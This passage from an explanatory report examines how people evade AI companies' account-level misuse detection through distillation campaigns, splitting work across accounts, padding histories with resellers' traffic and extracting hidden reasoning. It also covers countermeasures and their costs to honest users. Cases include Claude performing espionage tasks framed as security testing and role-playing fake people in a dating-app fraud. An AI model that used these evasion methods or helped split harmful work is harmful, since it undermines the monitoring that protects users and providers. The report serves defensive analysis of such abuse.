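DEC's signals probably fall in between. A language model can't control what an account's friends do, but it can hold friendly conversations with thousands of people, some of whom will accept a friend request. The political bots in Rome had already attracted thousands of real followers with little more than quotations, songs and stolen photos.

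## What have AI companies seen on their own services?

AI companies have published several cases in which people split work across accounts, and a few in which other customers' requests acted as padding. The largest cases involve distillation, training one AI model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to competitors secretly distilling Claude. Khilar simulated this kind of model extraction with 50 accounts.

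### Distillation through thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

A typical request looked harmless, such as one asking Claude to analyse data like an expert and explain its reasoning. But variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. The splitting was detectable because it produced so much repetition.

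These companies had reasons besides evading detectors to use so many accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so they needed fraudulent accounts to use it at all, and more accounts let them send more requests at once. The figure of 24,000 therefore doesn't show how many accounts someone needs to escape an account-level detector.

The companies got their access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which combines splitting with padding. The user in the earlier example paid $7.60 for 760 harmless requests, but a reseller's other customers pay for their own requests, so the padding costs the reseller little and may even earn a profit. The padding is also realistic because real people wrote it for their own purposes.

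Anthropic didn't publish what share of the network's traffic was distillation, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the padding diluted the evidence.

Mixing customers on one account can itself look odd. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour using the account to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic found that the account's operator shared network infrastructure with accounts it had already banned.

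A history like this is good evidence of reselling, but as with any shared account, it is hard to infer much from it about any one customer. Anthropic's classifiers let the requests about the virus research through because that research could also serve legitimate purposes.

### Larger campaigns and replacement accounts

Anthropic also attributed new distillation campaigns to Chinese companies in the September report. The table lists the five with published totals.

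| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380, for one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No number |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273, for one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

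The campaigns differed widely in how many requests they sent per account. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. In the ten-day period in the table, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or five or six per account per day. An account with 850 requests a day stands out by volume alone, but one with six doesn't, although a reseller's other customers may have sent more requests through the same account.

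Moonshot's requests were probably also harder to recognise by their content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who were using coding tools. The customers wanted ordinary help and thought they were using another model. The harm came from what Moonshot and DeepSeek did with the answers, so a genuine request could also be part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic doesn't explain how it recognised the forwarded requests.

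SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought some of its Claude transcripts from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't send the requests itself, so an account-level detector can at best flag the accounts that supplied the vendor.

Bans alone did little to stop Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Just Security reports that replacement accounts appeared within hours of earlier bans. Anthropic now tries to trace a reseller's suspicious traffic to a particular organisation and act against all of it together, instead of banning accounts one by one.

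Shared resellers make this difficult, because some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a service links all of a reseller's accounts but only a tenth of them belong to one campaign, the earlier pooling formula implies that the evidence against that campaign is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, as strong as it would be in a pool of only the campaign's accounts. Linking accounts to a reseller is therefore only a first step towards identifying the reseller's customer.

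### Making the answers less useful

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggests new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text that the model writes while it works towards an answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the financial journalist 许, describes a test of this text's value. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

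Anthropic made three kinds of change:

- **Access to the reasoning:** Claude now summarises its reasoning, and on some newer models, recently created developer accounts can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation. Attackers had used such edits to make Claude reveal the full text.
- **Blocking:** A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%.
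- **Repeated attempts:** Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges for the requests it blocks.

Only the last of these changes depends on an account's history. Users therefore gain nothing against the other two by padding their history, and they gain much less by splitting work across accounts than they would against a detector, because new accounts face the same restrictions. In terms of strategic classification, these restrictions lower the value of the project, and the charges raise its cost. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

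The 90 to 99% figure compares how much reasoning text distillers extracted before and after the new safeguards. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", the pieces of text that make up the reasoning. The figure doesn't cover final answers and summaries, which a competitor can still collect. The 71.8% score suggests that these are useful too, although knowing that model's score before training would make the test more informative.

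Such a count also covers only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. Suppose that distillers used to take 100 million tokens a day and Anthropic recognised 80 million of them. If it now recognises 4 million, the measured reduction is 95%. But if distillers have changed their methods and Anthropic now recognises only a fifth of what they take, the real amount is 20 million and the reduction is 80%, which is still large.

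Distillers have changed their methods before. In the September report, Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked.

### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI found a similar operation on its own service. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a coordinated attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, which began in early July. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the models, not by breaking encryption or getting into a database.

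Two months later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out a defence that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans whole networks of coordinated accounts at once, sometimes thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in a week. This shows that OpenAI links accounts on a large scale, but the number of bans doesn't measure recall or how many banned accounts were innocent.

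OpenAI also tested how often attempts to extract the reasoning succeed. The average success rate was 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). These rates come from internal tests, so they don't measure how much data real campaigns obtained.

Account-level detection is still needed even if only 0.2% of attempts succeed. Someone who spread 10,000 attempts across many accounts would expect about 20 to succeed, and might then reuse whatever had worked. To stop this, the service has to notice the thousands of failures and link the accounts behind them.

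Google has disclosed a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. That is less than 1% of the total Anthropic announced in the same month. The number of requests doesn't show whether the campaign padded its history or split work across accounts.

### One conversation per account

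People can also split work across accounts for much smaller projects. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. The finished malware came hidden in a fake version of a video game tool.

In the case OpenAI describes, users split work across accounts almost as finely as possible, and OpenAI mentions no padding. When an account's whole history is one conversation, an account-level detector has no more evidence than a request-level monitor.

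OpenAI still found the accounts, apparently early, and saw no sign that the malware had spread widely. It credits a "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how the process works, how many accounts there were, or how many conversations took place before it noticed. Some requests were suspicious by themselves, including one for help weakening Windows' built-in virus protection, and a request-level monitor may have flagged one of these first. Because the developer kept working on the same program, repeated code could then have led OpenAI to the other accounts.

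A second malware case comes closer to compositional harm. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes an operator who used a small number of accounts. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, so the operator asked for separate components and probably combined them elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that some of this code was not inherently malicious.

The same code kept appearing in different conversations, which set the operator apart from someone testing the model occasionally. The people behind the accounts had also posted about their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, which gave OpenAI evidence from outside its service. Without those posts, OpenAI might have found it much harder to distinguish the operator from a security researcher, who may also spend weeks improving one piece of code. OpenAI doesn't say whether it found the posts before or after it flagged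 the accounts.

### Harm that no single exchange reveals

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators had Claude carry out most of the work. They divided the attacks into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and they pretended to be testing their clients' defences. Anthropic said the sustained activity eventually led it to detect the campaign, but the attacks were already under way by then.

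This attack was a case of compositional harm, but Anthropic described the work as divided into tasks, so it is weaker evidence of splitting across accounts and no evidence of padding. The case does show that automating a large project can expose the attacker, because an attack on 30 organisations requires many requests, and a long series of them can look suspicious even if each one has an innocent explanation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, had since adopted the same way of working.

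The September report also includes a fraud in which even the individual tasks were harmless. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people on them, while telling customers they were talking to humans. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. No single exchange showed the deception or the payments, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. A longer history might not have exposed the deception either, since an honest companion app also produces millions of affectionate messages. The studio differed from an honest app in what it told its customers, and it told them this outside its exchanges with Claude.

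The studio also split its work, spreading its traffic over many throwaway accounts from resellers. Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts like these through its broader checks for account abuse, which don't need to detect the fraud itself. It doesn't say what first exposed this operation.

### How the companies linked accounts

The companies name the kinds of signal they use but not the thresholds or how they weigh one signal against another. In the February cases, Anthropic mentions:

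- **Payment:** DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods.
- **Timing:** The same accounts sent synchronised traffic, as if a program were distributing the work among them.
- **Repeated prompts:** Many accounts sent variations of the same request.
- **Request metadata:** The technical information attached to requests pointed to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
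- **Network information:** IP addresses and other infrastructure connected accounts to each other.
- **Outside evidence:** Other companies had seen the same groups on their services, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans.

Shared payment methods suggest that one operator, possibly a reseller, runs several accounts. Metadata that leads to a named researcher is better evidence of who the reseller's customer was.

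A single weak signal is rarely enough to link an account to a group. Suppose a service with a million accounts has identified one member of a group of 25. The odds that another random account belongs to the group are about 24 to a million. If members are 50 times as likely as strangers to be active at matching times, a match in timing raises the odds to about 1 to 830. If they are also 2,000 times as likely to send the same long, unusual prompt, the two matches together raise the odds to 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

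This multiplication assumes that the signals are independent, but for honest colleagues they often aren't. People at one company may share a payment card, an office network, working hours and a standard prompt simply because they work together. Counting each match as separate evidence would greatly overstate the probability that their accounts are part of a secret campaign.

Using different kinds of account can also make them harder to link. Moonshot used several kinds of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic instead relied on metadata to attribute the campaign to Moonshot.

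Companies can also link accounts by what users do with the answers. In 2026, OpenAI connected two groups of ChatGPT accounts partly through posts on the social network X. Fake X accounts tied to one group reposted something that a ChatGPT account in the other group had written, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within hours of each other. Shared targets also revealed coordination on the social platforms studied earlier. This method works only when users post the results publicly.

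When users divide work among competing services, no one company can see all of it, even by checking payment records and repeated prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly encountered people who appeared to use several AI models. The dating-app studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies and create pictures, and Anthropic says it shared its findings with those companies.

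### How far to trust the disclosures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with a stake in the subject. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and the companies it accused are its competitors. The attributions may well be correct, but outsiders can't check them without the account records. Publishing those records would expose customers and help attackers.

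US government statements offer some support. ASIS International reports on a White House memo that accused Chinese groups of using tens of thousands of accounts to evade detection. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a warning from three US agencies. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the warning as lacking any factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they may also have relied partly on the AI companies, so their statements aren't necessarily independent confirmation.

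The published cases are also not representative. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity rather than typical misuse, and everyone in these reports got caught, like the ban evaders on Wikipedia. If most known campaigns repeated their prompts, that may be because many campaigns do so, or because detectors find repetition easily. A person who spent months on a small project, with a few requests hidden among ordinary ones, would be much less likely to appear in such a report.

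The companies' case reports are good evidence that people split work across accounts and that resellers mix it with other traffic. They can't show how often either tactic succeeds, because they include only the cases the companies found.

A company could roughly estimate how many fraudulent accounts it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose one method finds 1,000 fraudulent accounts through payments, another finds 800 through repeated text, and 400 accounts are on both lists. The second method found 40% of the accounts on the first list. If the methods are independent, it should also have found about 40% of all fraudulent accounts, which puts the total at about 2,000. The two lists contain 1,400 different accounts, so both methods would have missed about 600. If careful users tend to evade both methods, the number missed is higher.

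## Which countermeasures help, and what do they cost honest users?

A service that can't find every hidden account can still make padding and splitting more expensive. Honest users usually pay part of that price.

| Countermeasure | Effect on padding | Effect on splitting | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, payment or identity checks | None | Each account costs more | Less privacy, and some people can't pass |
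| Limits on new accounts | Padding uses up the allowance | The project needs more accounts | A slow start |
| Trusted access | Ordinary accounts have less room to hide misuse | New accounts lack the restricted capabilities | Paperwork, and small teams may not qualify |
| Random audits | Padding doesn't lower the chance of an audit | Each audit still shows only one part | Strangers read innocent histories |
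| Sharing signals between companies | None | Work divided among companies is easier to link | One company's mistake can spread |

### What fake accounts cost

Many online platforms text new users a code to verify their phone number. Some businesses sell these verifications in bulk to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the prices daily for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK.

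The researchers also tested checks for fake US Facebook accounts, which worked only 21% of the time with one large seller but over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer had to pay for every failure, a 26-cent check that worked 21% of the time would cost $1.24 per account. The table assumes one check per account and no bulk discount, and adds a $20 subscription for comparison.

| Cost per account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
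|---|---|---|---|
| UK phone check, $0.10 | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| US phone check, $0.26 | $2.60 | $26 | $260 |
| US phone check with 21% success, $1.24 | $12.38 | $123.81 | $1,238.10 |
| Japanese phone check, $4.93 | $49.30 | $493 | $4,930 |
| One month's subscription, $20 | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

For the earlier 40-piece project worth $20, US phone checks for 40 accounts would cost $10.40, so the user could afford a separate account for each piece. At the Japanese price, $20 would buy only four accounts, as in the earlier example with $5 accounts. These prices are averages over many kinds of platform, so checks for AI accounts may cost more or less.

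Researchers at the University of Cambridge attribute the high prices of fake accounts in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules on photo ID. Governments can therefore make splitting more expensive, but only on services where a phone number's country matters. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, where other users can see the number's country. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where a fake account from any country will do. If a service accepts numbers from every country, users who split their work need to pay little more than the lowest price in the world for each account.

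### Identity checks and accounts that change hands

Extra identity documents are harder to get than extra phone numbers. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of a routine check. They need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

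If a service allowed only one account per identity document, someone who wanted 25 accounts would need 25 people's documents, and a banned user couldn't simply return. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is, so it is unclear whether it compares documents across accounts. OpenAI requires organisations to verify their identity before they can use its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expects one purpose to be tying each developer to a single organisation.

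An identity check shows who passed it, but someone else may use the account afterwards. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes sites that sell accounts with a good reputation. One offered Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300, and another sold TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name check. The price of these accounts limits splitting work across accounts more than the difficulty of the check does. Forty accounts would cost €12,000 at €300 each, but only £200 at £5 each.

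Stolen, rented and resold accounts can come with a long, honest history, so the new user doesn't have to pad it. Banning a stolen account punishes the victim. If the owner rented the account out, the identity document is genuine, so the service has to notice that someone else is using the account. It could repeat the identity check after a sudden change in behaviour, but this would also interrupt honest people who had changed jobs or started a new project.

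### Limits on new accounts

Services can restrict what a new account can do until it has paid, passed a check or built up a record. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for developers, describes limits that vary by usage tier. The security company Trend Micro recommended extra checks before giving new users bonuses, because it had seen groups open accounts in bulk and quickly cash out the bonuses.

Suppose a new account can send 20 requests a day and a model-extraction project needs 3,000 answers within a week. Without padding, the project needs 22 accounts. If nine out of ten requests are padding, it needs 215. A user who pads each account more heavily therefore needs more accounts, which the service could link. At $20 per account, the padding raises the cost from $440 to $4,300.

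These limits are much less effective against small projects. A user with 40 pieces could finish in two days from one account. Limits that loosen as an account ages also make old accounts more valuable to resellers. An honest customer with an urgent deadline may have to wait or go to a competitor.

### Wider access for people the company has vetted

Trusted-access programmes loosen a model's restrictions for people who can show who they are and why they need the access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's security programme, now called Daybreak, as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use the most sensitive capabilities.

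According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device for signing in) to join. They can apply only for the Blue tier, which reduces refusals for defensive work on some models. The Red tier is for approved organisations and covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists three tiers:

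| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The biology programmes focus on organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, have controls against misuse by their own staff, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar verification programme for life scientists.

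Trusted access can make padding less effective even among people who never apply. In the earlier calculation with toxicologists and pastry chefs, differences between honest users let someone hide about 765 harmful requests among 10,000. If vetting moved enough unusual professionals into a separate group to halve the variation ($\tau$) among the remaining users, that number would fall to about 404. The service could also compare the vetted users' requests with the work they had described.

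A programme that rewarded months of harmless use would encourage padding. Anthropic and OpenAI instead rely largely on evidence from outside the account. For example, Anthropic accepts a penetration-testing firm's recent public credit for finding a software flaw. OpenAI prohibits members from reselling their access or passing other people's requests through it, which should also keep unrelated customers' requests from diluting the evidence in a member's account.

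But a trusted account is more valuable to a thief, and a dishonest employee can pass every check. Security keys help against theft, and controls on staff help against insiders. The companies' rules are detailed, but they don't show how much misuse the programmes prevent.

They can also exclude capable people. An independent penetration tester, however skilled, can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and recent evidence of client work. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

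### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers select accounts regardless of suspicion score and examine each one's whole history. Padding doesn't lower the chance of selection, although it may still make the misuse harder to recognise. Splitting work across accounts makes reviewers more likely to select at least one of them, but they will see only part of the project.

Random audits are a slow way to catch rare misuse. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious, 1,000 random audits a month would find one malicious account about every ten months. Reviewers would have to read conversations from about 10,000 accounts, nearly all belonging to innocent people, for each malicious one they found, compared with 112 if they opened only flagged accounts.

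The audits are more useful for measuring what the detectors miss, which is how Facebook used its daily samples. But a sample of 20,000 accounts would contain only about two malicious ones, too few for a precise estimate.

Audits are more practical in a small trusted-access programme. The earlier user with $7.60 of padding and $62 to lose would stop profiting if reviewers caught 20% of padded accounts. Auditing 20% of a million accounts at five minutes each would take about 16,700 hours. Auditing the same share of a 2,000-account programme would take 33 hours. Members could also agree to audits when they joined.

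### Sharing signals between companies

If someone divides a project evenly among four AI companies, each company has half the evidence a single company would have had ($d$ falls from 3 to 1.5). Companies can recover some of the lost evidence by sharing repeated prompts, payment details or network addresses. Anthropic's distillation cases showed that this can work, since other companies had seen the same groups.

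The companies still have to link the accounts correctly, and a user may give each company a different name and card. Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose four companies each wrongly ban one customer in 1,000 a year, independently. Someone who uses all four has a one in a trillion chance of losing every account by mistake that year. If each company automatically copied the others' bans, the chance would be about one in 250. A shared signal is therefore a better reason to review an account than to ban it.

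### Who pays for a stricter rule

The theory of strategic classification usually asks how accurate a rule is after people adapt to it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, also count what adapting costs the people who deserve a good result. They define the social burden of a rule $f$ as

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' : f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; y = 1\Big]$$

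Here $y = 1$ means a person deserves approval, and $c(x, x')$ is the cost of changing their features from $x$ to $x'$. The burden is the lowest cost of getting approved, averaged over deserving people.

For example, a trusted-access programme might score applicants from 0 to 100, and everyone with a true score of at least 50 deserves access. Applicants can raise their score by collecting certificates and references. This costs $1 per point for people at a large firm, which has staff to help, and $3 per point for independent researchers. If access is worth $30 to each applicant, the firm's employees will pay for as many as 30 extra points and the independent researchers for as many as ten.

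With a threshold of 70, a deserving applicant with a true score of 50 must spend $20 at the firm or $60 as an independent. If the service raises the threshold to 75, these costs rise to $25 and $75, so the gap grows from $40 to $50. Milli and colleagues prove that if one group's costs are $\kappa$ times the other's and deserving people in both groups start with the same features, the gap in burden is $\kappa - 1$ times the burden on the group with lower costs. They also prove, under some conditions on the costs, that any rule more accurate than the best rule chosen without considering gaming imposes a higher burden.

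*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies which users are misclassified. In the example, a threshold of 80 would classify the firm's employees perfectly, and a threshold of 60 would do the same for the independents. If the service must use one threshold for everyone and chooses 70, it admits undeserving employees with true scores of 40 to 49 and rejects deserving independents with true scores of 50 to 59. Hu and colleagues prove that in their model the errors always favour the group that can raise its scores more easily.

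Subsidizing the disadvantaged group doesn't always solve this. In some cases, it leads the service to choose a stricter rule that leaves both groups worse off. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) takes a more direct approach by including the social cost when training the classifier, and presents this as a way to control the tradeoff with accuracy.

These results fit trusted access, where honest applicants have to collect documents, better than they fit padding.

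### Wrongful bans and appeals

Human review greatly reduces wrongful bans but may not make them rare. The detector in the earlier example flagged 90 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly confirmed 2% of the innocent ones, the service would ban about 86 malicious accounts and 200 innocent ones.

A second reviewer with the same error rates would need to check only those 286 accounts. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, requiring both to agree would leave about 81 correct bans and four wrongful ones. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a history that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead another.

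Appeals let users add information that the history lacks, such as a contract for a security test. Anthropic has a form for people who think it banned them wrongly, and its safeguards team investigates. But the secrecy that protects the detector also makes appeals harder, because users can't easily explain their requests if they don't know which ones caused the ban.

Identity checks can go wrong too. OpenAI apologised after a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove some people's Daybreak Blue access. It asked them to apply again but didn't promise to restore their access. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

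Some people can't pass identity checks at all. Anthropic doesn't accept expired documents, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement passport may have no acceptable document. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and members who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may permanently lose their accounts.

### The privacy cost of long histories

A longer history makes an account-level detector more accurate but also reveals more about the user. If someone spreads a project evenly over six months, a service with a 30-day retention limit like Anthropic's can see only about a sixth of it at once, and $d$ falls from 3 to about 1.2. The service could keep suspicious requests longer than the rest, but some of those would be honest users' most sensitive questions.

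Linking accounts also reduces privacy. A person may use separate accounts to keep work for their employer apart from their medical questions, and pooling the accounts shows both to the same reviewer. A wrong link can add a stranger's conversations to their history. Identity checks also connect these conversations to a legal name, which may discourage someone from asking about domestic violence or a crime at work.

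### What Clio can and cannot do

Some analysis can find misuse without examining each person's history. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across many conversations. It works in several steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private information.
2. The system groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
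4. A model writes a title and a general description for each remaining cluster.
5. Another model removes any description that still contains private information.

On 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

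Clio has already helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Padding wouldn't have hidden this spam, because Clio groups conversations instead of averaging each account's history, so harmless conversations about other subjects end up in other clusters. Clio can also show where a classifier flags too many innocent conversations, which could reduce wrongful bans.

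However, the third step discards the evidence a service would need against one person with a few accounts. Splitting a repetitive project among more accounts could let Clio detect it, but the pieces of a varied project would still go to different clusters. Even when Clio finds a suspicious cluster, its description doesn't identify anyone. The service has to look at the accounts behind the cluster before it can ban them, which brings back the loss of privacy.

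Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone could extract private information from this kind of system. The published Clio results also exclude business customers, so they give little evidence about misuse through developer accounts and resellers.

### Should identity checks be stricter?

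OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that identity checks can widen access. If a company can't tell defenders from attackers, it has to restrict both. Clear criteria such as a verified identity let it help more defenders without arbitrarily deciding who deserves to defend themselves. Supporters of identity checks can also argue that a ban does little to stop a user who can replace the account for 26 cents.

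The main objections to identity checks concern privacy. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worry about how companies will store and use their documents. Gadget Review notes that Anthropic's checks also collect a template of the user's face. Anthropic says that its partner, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic doesn't use them to train models. Anthropic can still view the records through Persona when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, so users have to trust both companies.

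Critics can also point out that verified accounts are for sale, so a well-funded group can buy one and get past an identity check that stops a refugee or a cautious journalist. This is a strong argument against relying on identity checks alone, but a weaker argument for dropping them, since many people who misuse AI services have little money.

The harm to honest users depends largely on how many people have to show a document. Suppose 1% of honest users can't or won't do so. If a service with 1,000,000 accounts checks everyone, it loses about 10,000 honest users to reach 100 malicious ones. If it checks only the 2% who want a dangerous capability, it turns away about 200. This favours the narrower checks that Anthropic and OpenAI use for security and biology work.

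Those checks can miss someone who builds a harmful project from ordinary-looking pieces, because that person may never ask for a restricted capability. A service could ask for identification when an account's whole history looks moderately suspicious, but with the detector in the earlier example, about 110 innocent people would have to provide it for every malicious user who did.
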